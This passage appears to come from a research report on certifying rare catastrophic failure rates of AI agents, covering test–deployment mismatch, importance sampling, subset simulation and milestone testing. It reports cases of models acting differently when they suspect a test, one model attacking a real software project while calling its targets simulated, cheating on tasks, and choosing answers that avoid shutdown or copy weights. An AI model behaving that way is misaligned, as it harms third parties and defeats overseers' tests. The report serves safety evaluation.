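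L is infinite if deployment includes anything that the test could never produce. The team can then use the total variation distance, η, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. A violation is one such event, so the limit becomes ε + η. If 1% of deployed runs use a tool that the test lacked and the rest match the test, η is 1%.

The table applies both corrections to a certificate for ε = 10^-4. The last column shows how many clean test runs would restore a limit of 10^-4 in deployment.

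| Difference from the test | Limit in deployment | Clean runs needed for 10^-4 in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| L = 5 | 1 in 2,000 | about 149,800 |
| L = 25 | 1 in 400 | about 748,900 |
| η = 0.001% | 1 in 9,091 | about 33,300 |
| η = 0.005% | 1 in 6,667 | about 59,900 |
| η = 0.01% | 1 in 5,000 | no number is enough |
| η = 1% | 1 in 99 | no number is enough |

More testing can make up for any finite L, but it can't reduce η. For the certificate to keep most of its value, η has to be about a tenth of ε or less, so here at most one deployed run in 100,000 can be of a kind that the test lacked. Confirming this at 95% confidence would take 299,572 deployed runs with no new kind of run among them, ten times as many runs as the original test. The team would also have to be able to recognize new kinds of runs.

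The two corrections can be combined. If every outcome, except those making up a share η of deployment, is at most L times as likely in deployment as in testing, the limit is Lε + η.

### Benchmark prompts and real queries

In July 2026, Kaur measured how much two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from what people type to chatbots. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored the similarity of texts in two ways. One method, TF-IDF, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to unusual ones. The other uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

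The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. By other distance measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so adding a second benchmark does not bring a test much closer to real use.

Kaur warns that ordinary traffic differs from attack traffic. Deployment includes both, so a collection of attacks could be very different from ordinary queries but similar to what real attackers send. Nobody can check this at scale, because no large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist.

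The similarity figures can't be converted into L or η either. They are averages, so a kind of query that makes up one in 10,000 would hardly change them, yet it could double a limit of 10^-4. Comparing prompts also leaves out the files, tools and web pages in an agent's test distribution. The figures are a good reason to doubt that the two distributions match, but a team can't use them to calculate how much to add to its limit.

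A mismatch can also make a limit too cautious. If harmful requests cause more violations than ordinary ones, a test of only harmful requests overstates the risk in ordinary use. But that condition is another assumption about the agent, and it fails for harms like accidental deletion, which can happen without a harmful request.

### Evaluation awareness

Even if a team copies its customers' tasks perfectly, its test runs could still differ in distribution from deployment, because the model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The clue might be an implausible company name or a server that responds too quickly, which occurs in test runs but rarely or never in deployment.

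In the worst case, a model never commits a violation while it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in a fraction *a* of test runs and never in deployment, then L = 1/(1 − *a*).

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This figure could be used as the value of a, which would make L 25. Only about 1,200 of 29,956 clean runs would then come from a model that did not suspect a test, and those runs support a limit of one in 400 instead of one in 10,000.

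The true factor could be much smaller, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may not believe that it is, and a model that does believe it may still act as usual. If the model also suspected a test in half of its deployed runs, L would be 12.5. The factor could also be larger, because a model can recognize a test without writing this down. UK AISI reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a transcript that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model didn't notice one.

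Anthropic also looks for awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that internal signals linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. If the model would have committed violations in those runs at the usual rate and awareness prevented all of them, L would be only about 1.75. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A certificate needs this information because the share of affected runs gives L only under a worst-case assumption.

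Experiments that change what the model is told can measure the effect directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, a factor of about five, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If the same factor applied to a catastrophe, a limit of one in 10,000 certified in testing would become about one in 2,000 in deployment. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor, and measuring it for a catastrophe would require enough violations to compare two rates.

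Tests can also make an agent look worse than it does in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A team therefore can't assume that a model's suspicion of a test makes the results look too good. However, a test that overstates the ordinary failure rate may still understate the rate of a rare catastrophe.

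### Telling a model that the target is real

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases were off. The rate of nine in 43 therefore doesn't directly apply to Anthropic's released products.

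In UK AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known the target was real. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so the software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The investigators edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools.

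After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every sample. Even when the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 samples.

A team preparing a certificate should not exclude a violation because the model said its surroundings were simulated. Correcting that statement did not change the behavior here, so the same behavior may well occur in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure. Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for running it, since a questionnaire would have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it was. However, the follow-up experiments were also simulations, and the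 model may not have believed the edits.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Several of the rates are hard to transfer to deployment:

- Mythos 5 made such an attempt in 60% of runs and considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2%. Later Anthropic models had rates between 0% and 1% but suspected an evaluation much more often, so their improvement may come from better behavior or from recognizing the test.
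- GPT-5.5 never made an attempt, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles. It might behave differently in a deployment where those obstacles are missing.
- GPT-6 Astra made an attempt in 32% of runs. In 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so the test may overstate how often it would attack a real target.

In UK AISI's tests, two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. UK AISI did not conclude that they never would, because the models may have recognized the tests and the tests covered few scenarios.

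If a behavior occurs only in conditions that a test excludes by design, running the test more times cannot bound how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

### Settings that change the distribution

The team's choice of settings can also change deployment. Suppose the company with the invoice-paying agent caps spending at $2,599.99, the highest cap that would have stopped every recorded fraud. Fraudsters who discover the cap may start sending smaller invoices. The old runs can meet the replay condition because they show what the agent would have done under each cap, but they don't show how fraudsters would respond to the cap.

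Zhu and Han extended scenario optimization to this situation in March 2026. They let the distribution depend on the settings and look for settings that are the best choice for the distribution they themselves produce. Their method alternates between collecting data and tuning:

1. Deploy the current settings and draw a fresh set of independent samples.
2. Solve the scenario program on those samples to get new settings.
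3. Deploy the new settings and repeat, with slightly more samples each time.

The number of samples per round only has to grow in proportion to d + ln t, where d is the number of settings and t is the round number.

The proof that this process converges needs several assumptions. The safety requirement must be convex, and each distribution must have a single best choice of settings. At least one choice must be safe with some margin under every distribution that the settings could produce. The distribution must also change gradually with the settings, so that moving them a small distance changes the violation probability of any fixed choice by at most a constant, S, times that distance.

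Finally, the reaction must be weak enough that if two teams start with different settings, their best next choices are at most K times as far apart as those settings were, with K below 1. With K = 0.5, ten rounds reduce an initial gap to about a thousandth of its size. If attackers react strongly, K can exceed 1, and the settings and the attacks may keep changing in response to each other.

The gradual-response assumption also lets us correct the certificate for the change in distribution. The scenario theorem bounds the new settings' risk by ε under the distribution that the old settings produced. Under the distribution that the new settings produce, the bound is ε plus S times the distance between the old and new settings. Suppose a $100 change in the deployed spending cap alters the violation probability of any given cap by at most 0.1 percentage points. Then the last round can change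 the cap by at most $1 without adding more than one in 100,000 to the bound. A team would rarely know S, because measuring it requires deploying several settings and watching how attackers respond.

Zhu and Han's convergence proof relies on the doubtful assumption that, with more samples, the scenario program's answer approaches the best settings whose violation probability is at most ε. A scenario program usually becomes stricter as samples accumulate, because a longer record is likely to contain a worse case. With one setting and a million samples, the average violation probability is at most about one in a million, even if the team would accept one in 1,000. This makes the settings safer than required, but the process may settle on settings that are more restrictive than the theorem implies, or fail to find any.

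In a numerical example, Zhu and Han simulate a guardrail, a linear classifier that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones using numerical representations of the text. As attackers rewrite their prompts, the classifier retrains on the results. In the plots, its weights quickly approach a stable point, but Zhu and Han give no violation rate for the final guardrail.

The formula for the attackers also seems to have the wrong sign. It moves each harmful prompt further into the region that the guardrail blocks, which makes the prompt easier to catch. If the simulation used this formula, its convergence is weak evidence about attackers who are trying to get through.

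A simpler approach is to freeze the settings, leave them in use until attackers have had time to adapt, and then test on fresh runs from the resulting distribution. The certificate is valid until the attackers change their methods again.

### Testing on real traffic

Drawing test tasks at random from deployment logs removes much of the guesswork about L. The test then has the same mix of tasks as deployment, including odd requests that no test author would have thought of. A developer whose agent is already in use can test the next version this way, if customers' privacy allows it.

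Logs cover only past use, though. A more capable agent may attract new kinds of work, and customers may trust it with accounts they withheld from the old one. If one run in 1,000 is of a new kind, η is 0.1%, and replaying logged traffic can't support a limit below 0.1%, no matter how many runs are replayed.

Attacks are also scarce in ordinary logs. If one deployed run in 10,000 involves an attack, 29,956 replayed runs contain about three. A clean record can still support a limit of 10^-4 for the current mix of runs, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens if attacks become common.

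To prepare for a change in the share of attacks, the team can set separate limits on the risk in ordinary runs and attack runs. Suppose 1% of runs in deployment involve attacks. With 97.5% confidence for each limit, 73,776 ordinary runs without a catastrophe bound the ordinary risk at 0.005%, and 736 attack runs without one bound the attack risk at 0.5%. The overall limit is then about one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If the share of attacks later rises to 10%, the team can recalculate the limit as about one in 1,800 without new tests, provided the attacks stay the same.

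Replaying a task also requires a copy of its environment. If the new agent calls a tool that the old one never used, the log won't contain the tool's response, so the team has to simulate it. The agent may then notice that it is being tested. To make this less likely, UK AISI developed software, based on the open-source testing program Petri, that simulates realistic deployment environments. Realistic simulation can reduce evaluation awareness, but the team still has to measure how often the agent recognizes that it is in a test.

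Monitoring an agent in real use removes the need to simulate deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model, but the most concerning behavior emerged only in later, monitored use. It argues for relying more on staged deployment and live monitoring than on pre-release tests.

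Live runs can cause real catastrophes. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the team would expect about three in 29,956 live runs. The team can instead require a person's approval for every irreversible action and count the harmful attempts. This bounds how often the agent makes a first harmful attempt, as long as the reviewer recognizes it and the agent doesn't know about the approval step. An agent that knows a person will check its work may be more or less careful than the same agent working alone.

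## Estimating events too rare for direct sampling

If each independent run is recorded only as pass or fail, certifying that the rate of catastrophic behavior is below ε takes about 3/ε runs with no failures. To certify a rate below one in a million with a few thousand runs, a team needs more information about each run, such as the probability of each word the model wrote or a score for how close the run came to disaster.

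Every method that uses such information adds an assumption, and most produce an estimate of V instead of a certificate. An estimate can be accurate, but there is no guaranteed limit on how often it will be far too low.

| Method | Extra information | Added assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A changed agent or choice of tasks that produces more violations | The changed test shows every important type of violation | Estimate |
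| Subset simulation | A score for how close each run came to a violation | Runs reach a violation by way of rising scores | Estimate |
| Extrapolation | Violation probabilities of the riskiest tasks tested | The trend among those tasks continues beyond the test | Estimate |
| Analysis of the network | The model's weights | A simplified description of the model's activations is accurate in the extremes | Estimate |
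| Milestone testing | Steps that the agent must complete in order | Success is no likelier in deployment than from the prepared test states | Certificate |

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the team tests a changed version of the agent that commits violations more often, then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the original agent produces a particular rollout x, and q(x) the probability that the changed version does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Then

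V = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over runs of the changed version, so the team can run that version N times, weight each violation by p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by N. The result is correct on average as long as the changed version can produce every violation the original can.

Suppose the original agent deletes a production database in one run out of 10,000, the changed version does so in one run out of five, and the two are otherwise alike. Each deletion has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. If 500 runs of the changed version contain 100 deletions, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million runs for the same precision.

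The team doesn't need to know the two deletion rates beforehand. It can calculate each run's weight from the probabilities that the two versions assign to its tokens. A tool responds the same way to the same command from either version, so the environment's probabilities cancel.

Long runs are a problem because each run's weight is a product of one factor per token. If the logarithm of each factor varies independently by about 0.1, the logarithm of the weight varies by about 10 over 10,000 tokens. Typical weights then differ by factors of thousands, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

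### When the changed version misses a type of violation

Suppose the agent in the example also leaks customer data in one run out of 2,000, and the change that makes deletions common reduces leaks to one run in a million. The true V is 0.06%, but 500 runs of the changed version have a 99.95% chance of containing no leak. In that case, the estimate is about 0.01%, one-sixth of the true value, and its standard error is still about 9% of the estimate.

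If a leak occurs, its weight is 0.0005/0.000001 = 500, so this single run raises the estimate to about 100%. The estimate is correct on average only because it is slightly too low in nearly every test and far too high in one of every 2,000. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) also warns that when failures are undersampled, an estimate from a limited number of runs will often be too low.

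As a safeguard, the team can use the original agent for a random half of the runs. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single leak can't distort the result. But the team finds leaks only as fast as the original agent produces them, so ruling them out takes about twice as many runs as direct sampling.

The team can certify a limit with fewer runs if it assumes that every violating run is at least r times as likely in the changed version as in the original. It can then divide the limit for the changed version by r. This is the same correction used for a mismatch between test and deployment, but here it lowers the limit. With r = 100, a limit of 1% on the changed version becomes 0.01% on the original, so 299 clean runs of the changed version replace 29,956 of the original. Nobody can check this assumption for a type of violation that has never appeared.

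### Sampling from an unsafe version of a model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies importance sampling to language models' single replies to a given question.

One reply per question is a weak test. In one experiment, five small and medium-sized models with safety training received 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

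Researchers can make harmful replies more common with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. They compare the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less often, without retraining.

A strongly steered model writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, and these have tiny weights. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the steered model close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token. They can also switch back to the original after a set number of tokens. From then on, both versions give every token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. They choose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point with a pilot on 10% of the questions.

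Angell and colleagues report that the method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flatter users or invent facts in reply to leading questions. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size, and the advantage was greater for the rarer behavior.

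The size of the errors is harder to judge because the reference values come from 10,000 direct samples per question, which is too few for the rarest replies. If only one of those samples is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful replies runs from about 0.00025% to 0.056%. The comparison also leaves out every question for which direct sampling found no harmful reply, and those cases are the most similar to a clean test record. For one such question, the weighted estimate for the model Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which no feasible number of direct samples could confirm.

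Mixing the two models token by token guarantees that the unsafe version can produce anything the original can, but this is a weak safeguard in long replies. With an equal mix, a reply's importance weight could in principle double with each token, reaching about 10^30 after 100 tokens. A sample of realistic size could still miss a type of harmful reply that the steering suppresses.

A precise estimate for one question is a poor guide to similar questions. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. Rewriting one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A rewrite of another question raised the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B from zero to 14%. A team therefore still needs many different tasks, as it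 does with repeated runs.

The method also requires access to the model's weights. For conversations, Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the ratios over all the turns, but they haven't tested it. An agent's runs are far longer than single replies, so the importance weights would be much more unstable.

### Choosing riskier tasks

A team can also leave the agent unchanged and give it riskier tasks. Uesato and colleagues did this with simulated robots, and their method needs no access to token probabilities.

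They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure, f, from the starting conditions of a run. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide training data, so the network learned mostly from failures of earlier, weaker versions. The test then works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random and predict f.
2. Run the agent on the task with probability √f, and otherwise discard the task and draw another.
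3. Count each failure as 1/√f failures.
4. Multiply the average count per run by the average of √f over all tasks.

The agent is therefore twice as likely to attempt a task with four times the predicted risk. If the predictions are accurate, this weighting minimizes the estimate's variance.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs, their method took 15,000 runs and direct sampling took 510,000. For a simulated racing car, their method took 750 runs and direct sampling took 11,000.

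This approach suits many agent developers, who have logs from earlier versions and can draw tasks more easily than they can run them. It also assumes that the new agent fails on the same kinds of task as the old ones. A more capable agent may stop making its predecessors' mistakes and fail in new ways, for example by finding a way around a permission check that stopped earlier versions. The predictor would give a low f to tasks that lead to these new failures, so developers would rarely run the agent on them.

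To limit the damage from a bad predictor, Uesato and colleagues suggest running direct sampling alongside the weighted test and using the direct estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but it helps only when the missed failures are common enough for direct sampling to find.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Suppose a violation is a run in which an agent moves more than $1 million, and the score of a run is the total amount it moves. The team carries out a batch of ordinary runs and finds that the top tenth moved more than $2,000. It then generates a new batch in which every run exceeds $2,000 and finds that the top tenth of these moved more than $10,000. If the threshold reaches $1 million after five such levels, the estimate is

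V ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in 100,000

To generate more runs above a threshold, the team takes a run that already exceeds it, rewinds to a random step and lets the agent continue from there. If the new run also exceeds the threshold, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the team keeps the old run and tries again. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a restricted distribution through a series of small changes. It requires an environment the team can restore to any earlier point. Runs generated this way resemble each other, so the team must repeat this process many times before the runs represent the full range above the threshold.

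According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), subset simulation takes about 100,000 samples, in five batches of 20,000, to estimate a probability of one in 100,000. Direct sampling would take about 10 million samples to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use the same cut-and-regenerate step to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, as scored by a standard readability formula. They favour texts with more extreme scores to varying degrees, instead of setting thresholds, and then combine the samples with importance weights. The original model's probabilities cancel out of these weights, so in principle the approach could work on a model whose token probabilities are hidden. They chose a model with only a few million parameters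 because they needed millions of samples.

Subset simulation needs a graded score to rank the runs that didn't fail. Uesato and colleagues rejected it for their robots because they had only a yes-or-no failure signal. Some agent catastrophes may have no natural score either. An agent can go from ordinary work to deleting a database in one command, so the team has no earlier stage to select.

A badly chosen score can also make the estimate too low. If the team counts data leaks as violations but scores runs by the money they move, it will discard most leaks at the first level.

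### Learning the score from examples

SCARCE, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, replaces a hand-written score with a learned one. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures.

The first test of SCARCE used images of handwritten digits, where a failure was a small disturbance of the image that changed a classifier's answer. Over 100 images, direct sampling gave an average failure probability of 0.4026%. Five versions of SCARCE's learned score gave between 0.402% and 0.403%, whereas a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.964%. SCARCE's mean error was about 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional version's.

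This event is too common to show how well the method estimates the probability of rare ones. The most accurate version used about 667,000 samples. The same number of direct samples would contain about 2,700 failures, enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 2%.

Wang and colleagues' second test concerned jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. An automated attacker rewrote its prompts for up to 20 turns, and another model, Llama Guard, judged the replies. They then estimated the chance of a jailbreak among a large population of users, only a small share of whom are attackers. When attackers made up between one in 1,000 and one in ten users, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so this close agreement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate to within 2.6%.

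The jailbreaks in this test were not rare either, since between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues made the event rare by multiplying the success rate by an assumed share of attackers. A team could measure the success rate directly and then do the same multiplication, which is how Wang and colleagues calculated the reference values.

SCARCE also needs labelled examples of the event. For the jailbreaks, it estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold, then multiplies by a correction factor based on the share of high-scoring cases that are real jailbreaks and the share of jailbreaks that score highly. A team that has never observed its catastrophe has no examples from which to estimate this factor. When Wang and colleagues kept the old factor for another style of attack, the error was about 42%. Refitting it on labelled examples of the new attacks reduced the error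 to 2.9%.

The theorem in SCARCE shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability. With δ = 5%, the estimate is more than 20 times too high at most 5% of the time. A safety certificate has to limit how often the estimate is too low. The theorem doesn't do this, since a procedure that always returned zero would satisfy it. The appendix is therefore mistaken when it describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound.

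### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave over many more queries than they test. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. They can sometimes measure this probability even if no sampled reply shows the behavior, because a model assigns a probability to every possible sentence.

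They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a probability of 10^-6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of 10^-2.67, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 has 10^-1.78, or 1.7%.

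The method transforms each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p), fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rank, and extends the line. The use of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a big sample. For one broad class of distributions, those values have what is called a Gumbel tail, so the highest scores fall approximately on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank.

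The forecasts were tested on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query in a set of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, as a convenient stand-in for harmful answers in general.

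The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A 95% certificate can be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range with their forecasts and leave this to future work. They also assume that deployed queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

They also forecast whether a model given one of 100,000 different system prompts would choose multiple-choice answers that increased its power, avoided a shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. When no tested prompt had made the bad answer the more likely choice, forecasts of the share of prompts that would do so were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

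For an agent, the elicitation probability of a task is the chance that a run of it ends in a violation, which can't be replaced by the probability of a single sentence. If no run has ended in a violation, estimating it from repeated runs gives zero for every task, leaving no nonzero values to fit a line to. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling, which might supply the missing probabilities. They used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 rewritten questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the random split appears to have put rewrites of the same question in both groups, which would make the prediction easier than it would be for new questions.

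*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) gives reason for caution about extrapolation in general. It examines how many samples are needed to estimate a small probability to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence. Simple counting needs about 480 divided by the probability, or 480 million samples for a probability of one in a million.

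If the team knows that the data follow an exponential distribution, about 154,000 samples are enough by their formula. But a standard method from extreme value theory fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible curve for the far end of the data. For probabilities of around one in a million or higher, this method needed more samples than counting, even when the data came from that distribution. With data from a somewhat different distribution, the estimate for a one-in-a-million event was still not within 10% after more than a billion samples.

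The estimate can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data. Ahn and colleagues fitted a bell curve and a generalized Pareto distribution to a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The estimated chance of exceeding 16.3 was about four in a million with the bell curve and about 1,000 times higher with the generalized Pareto distribution.

These results show that a good fit within the tested range is weak evidence about what happens far beyond it. They don't refute the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who used a different type of tail and often needed only the right order of magnitude. But Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over increases in scale of up to a factor of 1,000, and an agent's deployment may exceed its test by a much larger factor.

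### Looking for risk inside the network

All the methods above depend on test runs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using the model's structure to estimate the risk, without finding any input that causes a catastrophe.

One version describes the activations in the first layer with a simple distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve. It then calculates the closest-matching distribution for the next layer, and so on until it reaches a detector that labels the output as catastrophic or safe. The estimate is the probability of the catastrophic label.

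For example, a detector might report a catastrophe only if 20 of the model's features are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of a report is 0.01^20, or 10^-40, which is too small to detect by sampling. But this estimate is valid only if no hidden common cause activates the features together.

The approach is mainly a research proposal. The Alignment Research Center reports that the approach had not yet done better than importance sampling in its experiments. The approach also needs a detector that catches catastrophes reliably, which the center says nobody knows how to build.

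### Testing a catastrophe stage by stage

Some catastrophes require an agent to complete several steps. To set up a copy of itself on a rented server, for example, an agent might have to get money, open an account, install software and start the copy. A team can test each step separately by setting up the test with the previous steps already complete.

Testing steps separately takes fewer runs only when a catastrophe requires more than one step, because the steps' probabilities multiply. If each of four steps succeeds at most 3.16% of the time, whatever happened before, the probability that all four succeed is at most one in a million. Establishing that one-in-a-million bound at 95% confidence takes 24 failed attempts at each step, or 96 in total, instead of nearly three million runs of the whole task without a catastrophe.

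In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what one can certify from such a record when an agent can keep trying. They call the steps milestones and each try at a milestone an attempt. The result depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

They apply their analysis to a published test by Phuong and colleagues (2024), who gave two Gemini 1.0 models tasks related to spreading and sustaining themselves. In one task with four milestones, both models failed all ten unguided runs from every prepared state. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation to put the chance of completing the whole task in a single trial below one in 2,700, but made no claim about repeated attempts.

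The new calculation works as follows. Let p₁ to p₄ be the success probabilities at the four milestones. The chance that all 40 runs fail is

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10

At 97.5% confidence, the team can rule out any combination of the four probabilities that makes this probability smaller than 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, their product is largest when all four equal 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones is therefore at most 0.088^4, about one in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the whole task would only show that this chance is at most 8.8%.

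If the agent can make B attempts and every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. This streak can end at any attempt from attempt 4 to attempt B, which gives B − 3 possible positions, so the risk of completion is at most (B − 3)/16,600. The risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

This sum counts some possibilities more than once, so it overstates the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extend the limit to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted proof that covers every combination of probabilities consistent with the record. At 186 attempts, the combination with four equal probabilities has a risk slightly above 1%.

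If the agent keeps all its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. With a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same 40 failures are therefore enough to certify a 1% limit for no more than ten attempts.

Checkpoints give results in between. If the agent keeps its progress once it has passed the second milestone, their general formula certifies 20 attempts.

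| Progress that a failure erases | Attempts with a certified completion risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| All of it | 169, or 185 with the computer-assisted proof |
| Progress since the start or the halfway checkpoint | 20 |
| None | 10 |

For agents, the last row may often be the realistic one. After an agent makes a mistake, the accounts it opened and the software it installed on a server remain until someone notices and removes them. Resetting the environment after each failure is therefore a useful safeguard, and it also strengthens the certificate.

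The difference grows with the number of attempts. To certify a 0.01% risk over a million attempts at four milestones, a team needs about 1,200 failed test attempts if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none.

This procedure 's result is a certificate, unlike the estimates above. If its assumptions hold, the procedure wrongly certifies an agent at most 2.5% of the time. One assumption is that the agent must pass the milestones in the listed order. An agent that steals access to a running server doesn't need money or an account, so a limit based on those steps would not cover it.

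The other main assumption, the transport assumption, is that after any sequence of events, success rates from the prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment. A hidden common cause can violate it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo showing that, if the steps can depend on each other in any way, testing them separately is worth no more than testing the whole system. The 40 failures would then support an upper limit of about 9% on a single trial, instead of one in 16,600.

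The agent may also do better in deployment because it learns from its failures, or because it understands a server it set up itself better than one a tester prepared. Højmark and colleagues (2024), as cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. Small errors at each milestone multiply, as the savings do. If the deployed agent succeeded twice as often at every milestone as the record allows, its risk over 169 attempts would be about 12% instead of 1%.

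Testing this assumption requires comparing the prepared states with those an agent reaches by itself at the later milestones. Both Gemini models failed at the first milestone every time, so the team could not make this comparison.

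## What published agent evaluations certify

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues could calculate a certificate from Phuong and colleagues' test because it came with exact counts of ten failed runs at each of four milestones. Many published evaluations give a percentage without the counts behind it. The available counts mostly support limits between 0.1% and 35%, which are useful for common failures but far too high for a catastrophe.

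### Eight safety test suites

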